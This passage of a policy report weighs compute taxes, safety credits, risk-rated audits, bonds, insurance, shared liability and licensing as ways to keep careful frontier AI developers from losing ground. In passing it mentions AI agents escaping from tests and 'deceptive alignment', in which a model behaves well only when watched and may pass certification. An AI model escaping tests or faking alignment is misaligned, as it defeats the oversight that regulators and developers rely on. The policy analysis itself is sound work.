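The clean-air and mortgage studies support the worry that work moves toward firms with lighter burdens. Neither shows those firms taking over all the work, and many of the small chemical plants failed. The Texas study supports the opposite claim for a charge that depends on each firm's record and that bankruptcy cannot cancel. A flat AI tax that exempted small developers would resemble the clean-air rules more than the Texas bonds.

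But there are few frontier developers, while Boomhower had records for more than 8,000 oil and gas producers. With that many companies, an insurer can compare safety records, and it doesn't matter much if one careful driller leaves by mistake. If one of three leading AI laboratories leaves, each of the others loses one of its two closest competitors. We can't predict which laboratory would leave from an average tendency among thousands of drillers. An insurer would also have very little to base a premium on, since no developer has yet caused a catastrophe.

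AI also has higher fixed costs. The small chemical firms that opened in clean counties around 1980 each invested roughly half a million dollars in equipment. A frontier lab needs billions, so work displaced by a tax on the leaders would go to a few developers that already have money rather than to many small rivals. The exits in Texas are a poor guide to how startups such as Safe Superintelligence would react. Small drillers could afford neither the premium nor the damage from an accident. A startup with $2 billion can easily afford a modest tax, so it would probably stay, as the largest drillers did.

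Companies that modify open-weight models are more like the small chemical plants. They need little capital, they can start almost anywhere, and a regulator may not know they exist. The clean-air record suggests that enforcement would reach them last.

None of these industries rewards being first as much as AI development does. If a driller leaves oil in the ground this year, another company can still pump it next year, and a cement maker can lose a customer without losing the whole market. An AI developer that falls a few months behind might lose the most valuable customers for good. It could cut safety work to catch up, as in some of the race models, and its rivals might then speed up or slow down. Studies of drillers and factories can show where work moves after a policy change, but they contain almost no evidence about racing.

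The harm is also distributed differently. The harm from orphan wells grows with their number, so the fall from 16 to 3 a month was a great improvement, even though some companies still abandoned their wells. In AI, most of the risk could come from a single developer. Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a tenth has a 5% chance. These chances add up to 5.9%. A tax that drove out five of the nine would remove half the developers but reduce the total only to 5.4%. Driving out only the tenth would reduce it to 0.9%.

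Boomhower could also count orphan wells and rule violations within a few years of the new law. Even if an AI tax doubled the annual chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 1%, the next decade would most likely pass without one. A government would therefore have to judge the tax by smaller incidents, such as agents escaping from tests, but developers that look less carefully for those incidents report fewer of them.

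## Can a tax be designed so that careful developers do not lose ground?

A flat tax on compute takes as much from a developer that buys safeguards as from one that skips them. To do better, a tax has to apply to less cautious developers wherever they work and however little they earn. The government has to be able to observe whatever the tax rewards, and it should be hard for firms to qualify for a lower bill without becoming safer.

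### Collecting the tax from chip sellers and cloud providers

A government can collect a compute tax from the companies that sell AI chips and rent out machines. These companies are few, and they record every sale. They would pass at least some of the tax on to their customers, including startups without revenue, open-weight developers, and foreign developers that rent American machines. Few other designs would tax as much of the frontier work done at home.

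But a chip seller doesn't know how careful its customers are. The tax would stop untaxed domestic rivals from gaining on careful developers, but those developers would still pay tax on the computing they use for safety.

A one-time tax on chip sales also favors developers that already own chips. Suppose the tax is $4,000 a chip. If a large developer with 100,000 chips and a startup with none each buy 10,000, each pays $40 million. That is about $360 for every chip the large developer then owns, and $4,000 for every chip the startup owns. The large developer would get this advantage whether or not it was the more careful of the two. A tax on each hour of use would apply equally to old and new chips.

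Developers could avoid the tax by using machines in other countries. American export rules show that a government can sometimes regulate chips used abroad. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for any data center, in any country, that supplies significant computing to companies headquartered in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). A tax would be harder to extend abroad than a license, because the U.S. Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

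### Exempting safety work

In the earlier compute example, each firm uses 100 units of compute, taxed at $10 a unit. The careful firm devotes 25 of its units to safety, and the careless firm devotes 5. The government could exempt safety work from the tax, but the careless firm might then relabel 20 units of its capability work as safety.

| | Careful firm's bill | Careless firm's bill | Careful firm's tax per unit of capability work | Careless firm's tax per unit of capability work |
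|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | $1,000 | $1,000 | $13.30 | $10.50 |
| Exemption, honest reports | $750 | $950 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Exemption, careless firm relabels 20 units | $750 | $750 | $10.00 | $7.90 |

The exemption works if both firms report honestly. Each pays $10 per unit of capability work, and safety work becomes cheaper relative to capability work, so both have a reason to do more safety work.

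After the relabeling, the careful firm pays 27% more than its rival for each unit of capability work, just as it did without the exemption. The government also collects $500 less than it would have without the exemption.

Relabeling is hard to catch. A developer might test whether its model can break into computers to help it decide whether to release the model, or it might run the same test to make the model better at breaking in. An auditor would have to find out what the developer did with the results.

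Relabeling saves the careless firm $200. If auditors catch it 10% of the time, the back tax and penalty together must exceed $2,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Capping the exemption at 10 units per firm would limit the lost revenue but would also leave most of the careful firm's safety work taxed.

Tax authorities already have this problem with research credits. A U.S. Treasury rule is meant to stop companies from claiming a credit for renting their own computers back to themselves, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*. The article supports OpenAI's complaint that the rule may also exclude genuine research on computers that a company reserves in someone else's data center.

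### Tax credits for safety research

A government could instead pay developers to do safety research. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), propose a tax credit for such research, incentives for buyers of secure AI products, and a way to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers. They argue that a credit can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. The credit raises nobody's costs, so it gives careful developers no reason to cut back and causes no leakage, but it also doesn't slow frontier work.

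The credit may also be too small to change much. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say that laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on capabilities than on safety. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets the credit at 25%. At that rate, a laboratory that spends $1 billion on capabilities and $10 million on safety would get $2.5 million.

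Arbel replies in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) that the credit only has to affect where a research director sends the next team of engineers or cluster of chips, not compete with the whole budget. He points to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases. The companies already had money, but they were spending it elsewhere. He also notes that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing to a safety team and later gave it 1% to 2%.

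Arbel is right that a small credit can change a close decision. A 25% credit reduces the cost of a $4 million safety project to $3 million, which makes it worthwhile for a developer that values it at $3.5 million. A developer that sees no value in the project still won't pay $3 million for it, so the credit would have the least effect on the developers that care least about safety. A startup with no taxable profit would also get no immediate benefit unless the government paid the credit in cash.

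ARI would require a developer to spend more on safety than it did the year before, publish its findings, and keep a public policy on how it handles dangerous capabilities. The spending rule is meant to stop developers from collecting money for research they would have done anyway. But a developer whose total budget doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion would meet the rule by raising its safety spending from $100 million to $110 million, even though safety would fall from 10% of its budget to 5.5%. A developer that spent $250 million on safety every year would fail the rule because its spending had not risen.

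Arbel also considers the objection that developers would present capability research as safety research. He thinks elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational, because developers already have enough reason to invest in capabilities. That may be true of diverting money, but a developer can relabel research without diverting anything, by doing the work it had already planned and describing it differently on a form. Arbel still takes the problem seriously, and his proposal with Eyal-Cohen includes audits.

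### Rewards for buyers and penalties after a failure

Arbel suggests giving customers a tax credit of, say, 10% when they use AI services that pass a safety certification. Foreign developers that want American customers would have a reason to qualify, as Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers did when the United States rewarded energy efficiency. A careful developer could gain ground because its product would cost customers less.

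This would work better for companies that sell AI services than for those that publish their models for free. It also depends on a certificate that nobody yet knows how to write. A laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use, but Arbel's list of properties includes resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well only because it is being watched or trained. Such a model might well pass the test. He proposes starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year.

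Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier version of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's article, describes how its penalties would work. If a developer's system caused a significant safety failure, the government would take back the developer's tax benefits. It would also add surcharges for preventable risks, and the penalties would fund independent safety research.

The government cannot penalize a developer by taking back benefits it never claimed. If a careful firm that has claimed $50 million in credits and a careless firm that has claimed none have the same accident, taking back the credits penalizes only the careful firm. The surcharges are therefore essential, because they can apply to both. But the government would collect them after the accident, when a small firm might be bankrupt. A developer that expects a penalty also has a reason not to look for incidents.

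Narotzki, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel acknowledge that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI safety and that firms could relocate to avoid penalties.

### Charging more for higher audited risk

Auditors can't measure the chance of a catastrophe, but they might be able to sort developers roughly into low-risk and high-risk groups. Suppose the government charges the low-risk group $1 million per unit of frontier work and the high-risk group $5 million, and these rates match the true expected harm.

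| Quality of the audits | Careful developer's average tax per unit | Careless developer's average tax per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | $1.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Right 80% of the time | $1.8 million | $4.2 million |
| No better than a coin toss | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Right about careful developers 80% of the time, but fooled by careless ones 90% of the time | $1.8 million | $1.4 million |

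Even a crude audit favors careful developers if it is more accurate than chance. It becomes worse than a flat tax if careless developers pass it more often than careful ones. This could happen if a careless developer trained its model on the test questions while a careful one worked on dangers the test didn't cover.

A developer could also get a low tax rate by keeping poor records of its own incidents. To avoid rewarding that, the government could keep the rate the same when a developer promptly reports an incident and raise it when auditors find one the developer hid.

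The government could place every developer in the high-risk group until it proved that it was low-risk. A developer that refused an audit would pay $5 million per unit of frontier work, and the government would need to know only how much of that work the developer did. This would solve much of the problem posed by startups that outsiders know almost nothing about. But a $20 million audit that Google would barely notice could ruin a careful startup, so the government might have to pay for the audits.

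### Returning the money to developers that meet a standard

The government could also tax all developers and return the money to those that meet a safety standard. In the compute example, the two firms pay $1,000 each. If only the careful firm meets the standard, it receives the full $2,000 and ends up $1,000 ahead. If both meet it and share the money equally, each gets its $1,000 back. The careful firm would lose its $1,000 gain if its rival got a refund by cheating, so it has a good reason to report the cheating.

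A refund can also cancel the tax's effect on frontier work. If the careful firm is the only one that qualifies, it pays $10 in tax on each extra unit of compute and gets that $10 back. The government could avoid this by fixing the refund in advance, for example at $1,500. The careful firm would still come out ahead, but it would not get back the $10 in tax on each extra unit.

The careful firm might spend the refund on frontier work anyway, which is not always an improvement. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing a developer only somewhat more careful than its rivals can often be harmful.

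A refund also gives developers a strong reason to lobby for a weak standard. If every developer qualifies, they all get their money back and the tax changes nothing. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies are better organized and funded than the workers and communities an AI tax is supposed to help, so the political process could weaken the tax in ways that protect established firms and shift costs to smaller ones.

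### Bonds and compulsory insurance

When Texas required drillers to post bonds, insurers charged small drillers with poor records more, which drove them out. A cash deposit would do much less to separate careful AI developers from careless ones, because no insurer would charge the careless ones more.

Suppose every frontier developer must deposit $1 billion, which it loses if its model causes a disaster. If tying up the money costs 5% a year, the deposit costs each developer $50 million a year. A careful developer with a 0.1% annual chance of disaster also expects to lose $1 million a year, and a careless one with a 1% chance expects to lose $10 million. The careless developer's total expected cost is $60 million a year, about 18% more than the careful developer's $51 million, although it is ten times as likely to cause a disaster.

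Insurance for the same $1 billion would cost the two developers about $1 million and $10 million a year, plus the insurer's expenses, if the insurer could tell them apart. But an insured developer has less to lose from an accident. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can charge according to risk, inspect its customers, make them pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover them.

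Insurers have sometimes failed to do this. Trout cites critics who found that insurers underpriced policies to win customers and encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

Trout thinks insurance is most promising for catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers, because customers have little reason to demand protection for strangers. He would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialized insurer, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. Developers could not use their own insurance subsidiaries to meet the requirement. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it didn't fund the research.

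An insurer with inspection rights could learn more about a developer than a tax office could. But Trout's plan covers only a few major developers, so a careless startup could remain outside it. If the government extended the requirement to newcomers, the established developers that owned the mutual would have some say over what their new competitors paid.

Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), takes nuclear power as its model. The developer alone would be liable for certain catastrophic accidents, whether or not it was negligent, but only up to a fixed amount. The limit makes the risk easier to insure, and Trout notes that a company can't pay more than its assets allow anyway. But if the limit were $10 billion, a $300 billion disaster would leave $290 billion uncovered, and the premium would not reflect that part of the risk.

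### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the losses, all the other frontier developers pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky that developer is, which the government would estimate from measures such as its compute, the number of parameters in its models, and its AI revenue.

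These measures are easier to observe than caution, but they mostly reflect size. Suppose a startup with $2 billion causes a $300 billion disaster. A careful developer that owes half of the remaining $298 billion would pay $149 billion. If the startup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the disaster each year, the careful developer's expected cost is $149 million a year, and it loses ground because it is larger.

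In return, the careful developer has a strong reason to make the startup safer. Friedman expects developers to monitor each other, share safety tools, agree on common practices and set up mutual insurance. Developers understand the technology better than regulators do and can act faster. He would exempt genuine safety agreements from antitrust law if necessary, though large developers might use such agreements to keep out competitors. The plan also gives careful developers no obvious way to force a startup to cooperate.

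A developer might become less careful if others share the cost of a disaster it causes. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible developer pay everything it has before anyone else contributes. But he worries that bankruptcy could send its staff and technology to less scrupulous owners, including foreign competitors. That would be a composition effect caused by liability instead of a tax. His alternatives include having the others pay earlier but treating their contributions as loans that the responsible developer must repay.

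The whole plan depends on a court first finding somebody liable, and it cannot easily collect from foreign developers with no American assets.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes a narrower rule that would share liability only among those at fault. If a company that deploys generative AI and a person who uses it both act negligently and cause the same harm, the victim could collect the full damages from either, including the company, which usually has more money. A careful developer would not pay for a rival's accident under this rule, but victims would still not be fully compensated if the damage exceeded what the negligent parties owned.

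### Charging data centers and AI services abroad

President Trump's threat on November 20, 2026, to tax foreign data centers might seem to keep developers from moving abroad. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said he would not allow a planned data center in Finland.

Only Congress can impose taxes, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* points out. Two days after Trump's announcement, IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) reported that the plan was not settled policy and that he had not said which legal power he would use.

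Trump's stated aim is to stay ahead of China in AI. His threatened tax on American companies that build data centers abroad would have a serious gap as a way to help careful developers, because it would not apply to foreign competitors. Mint's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US firms building data centres abroad* notes that nothing in his remarks suggests Indian companies would pay the tax for data centers in India.

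A U.S. tax on foreign data centers would make more sense alongside a tax on domestic computing. If both rates were 10%, an American developer would save no tax by moving its computing abroad. Taxing only foreign data centers would raise American developers' costs abroad without making anyone safer.

Developers could also rent foreign machines instead of building data centers. Trump did not say whether leased centers would count, according to the Australian Computer Society. The society cites an industry group's estimate that companies renting space to others own 87% of Australia's data center capacity. OpenAI expects to be the first major customer of one such company's new center in Sydney. A tax would cover that arrangement if it applied to the use of data centers, not just their construction.

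A tax on imported AI services would reach foreign developers with American customers, but only for part of their work. Suppose an American and a foreign developer each spend $500 million on computing, and the tax is 10%. The American developer owes $50 million. If the foreign developer makes a tenth of its sales in the United States and is taxed on the same share of its computing, it owes $5 million.

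The government could even out the tax bills by refunding the American developer's tax on its foreign sales. If nine-tenths of its sales were abroad, the developer would also owe $5 million. But the refund would remove most of the tax's incentive to slow down, even though the danger from training a model doesn't depend on where the customers live.

Charging the foreign developer for all of its computing would be fairer to American companies, but the developer might leave the American market. It could also publish its model and let American companies run it, which would leave no imported service to tax.

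### Would a license or a common rule work better?

Unlike a flat tax, which charges careful and careless developers equally, a license or common rule can require careless developers to make changes that careful ones have already made. Suppose the law requires every developer to use at least 25 of every 100 units of compute for safety. The careful firm in the earlier example changes nothing, while the careless firm has to move 20 units from capability work to safety.

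A licensing requirement can also stop a developer that could afford any plausible tax. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may treat a tax as the price of carrying on, which is especially worrying when money can't undo the harm. A developer that fails the safety requirements for a license cannot legally proceed, however much profit it expects.

A common rule also slows every developer it covers at once, which in Gan's model reduces risk much more than one laboratory slowing down alone. Guerreiro and colleagues' policy of limited trials before full release likewise doesn't require regulators to find out which developers are optimistic about the danger.

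Rules don't solve the measurement problem, though. The careless firm could meet the 25-unit requirement by relabeling 20 units, just as it could to get the exemption. Requirements that are easier to check, such as letting outsiders test a model before its release, would be harder to fake.

Mistakes also do more harm under a license than under a risk-based tax. An auditor's mistake makes a careful developer overpay for a while, but a regulator who wrongly denies it a license stops its work. Long applications would be hardest on small firms. Once a developer has its license, it gains nothing from becoming safer than the law requires.

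The best argument for combining a license with a tax is that the license would keep out developers below a minimum standard, and a tax on the remaining risk would give the others a reason to keep improving. This works only if the tax falls when risk falls. A flat tax on compute would charge the most careful licensed developer the same rate as one that barely met the standard.

A tax could also pay for inspectors. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal year 2026 for CAISI. A 1% tax on $1 billion of computing would raise the same amount. They also note that Congress can pass tax legislation through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A licensing law would usually need enough votes to overcome a filibuster, so lawmakers may be able to pass a tax long before a licensing requirement.

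Arbel makes a similar case for starting with tax credits. Developers and regulators don't yet know which practices make frontier models safe, and paying for research could help them write better requirements later. Until then, though, a credit would not stop anyone from training or releasing a dangerous model.

Licenses and common rules can miss the same developers that taxes miss. A Chinese laboratory training on its own chips doesn't need an American license, and a criminal who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model won't apply for one. A license requirement that starts at a fixed amount of compute would cover less each year, just as a tax threshold would. Licensing chip exports extends a government's reach, but only while foreign developers need those chips.

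A rule that careful developers already meet gives them almost no reason to cut back, so it leaves little work for developers the law doesn't cover to take over. A flat tax charges careful developers for every unit of work, however careful they are. But a rule that required them to work much more slowly would risk the same leakage as a tax. Preventing that would require other governments to adopt similar limits, or enough control over chips to stop developers elsewhere from taking up the work.
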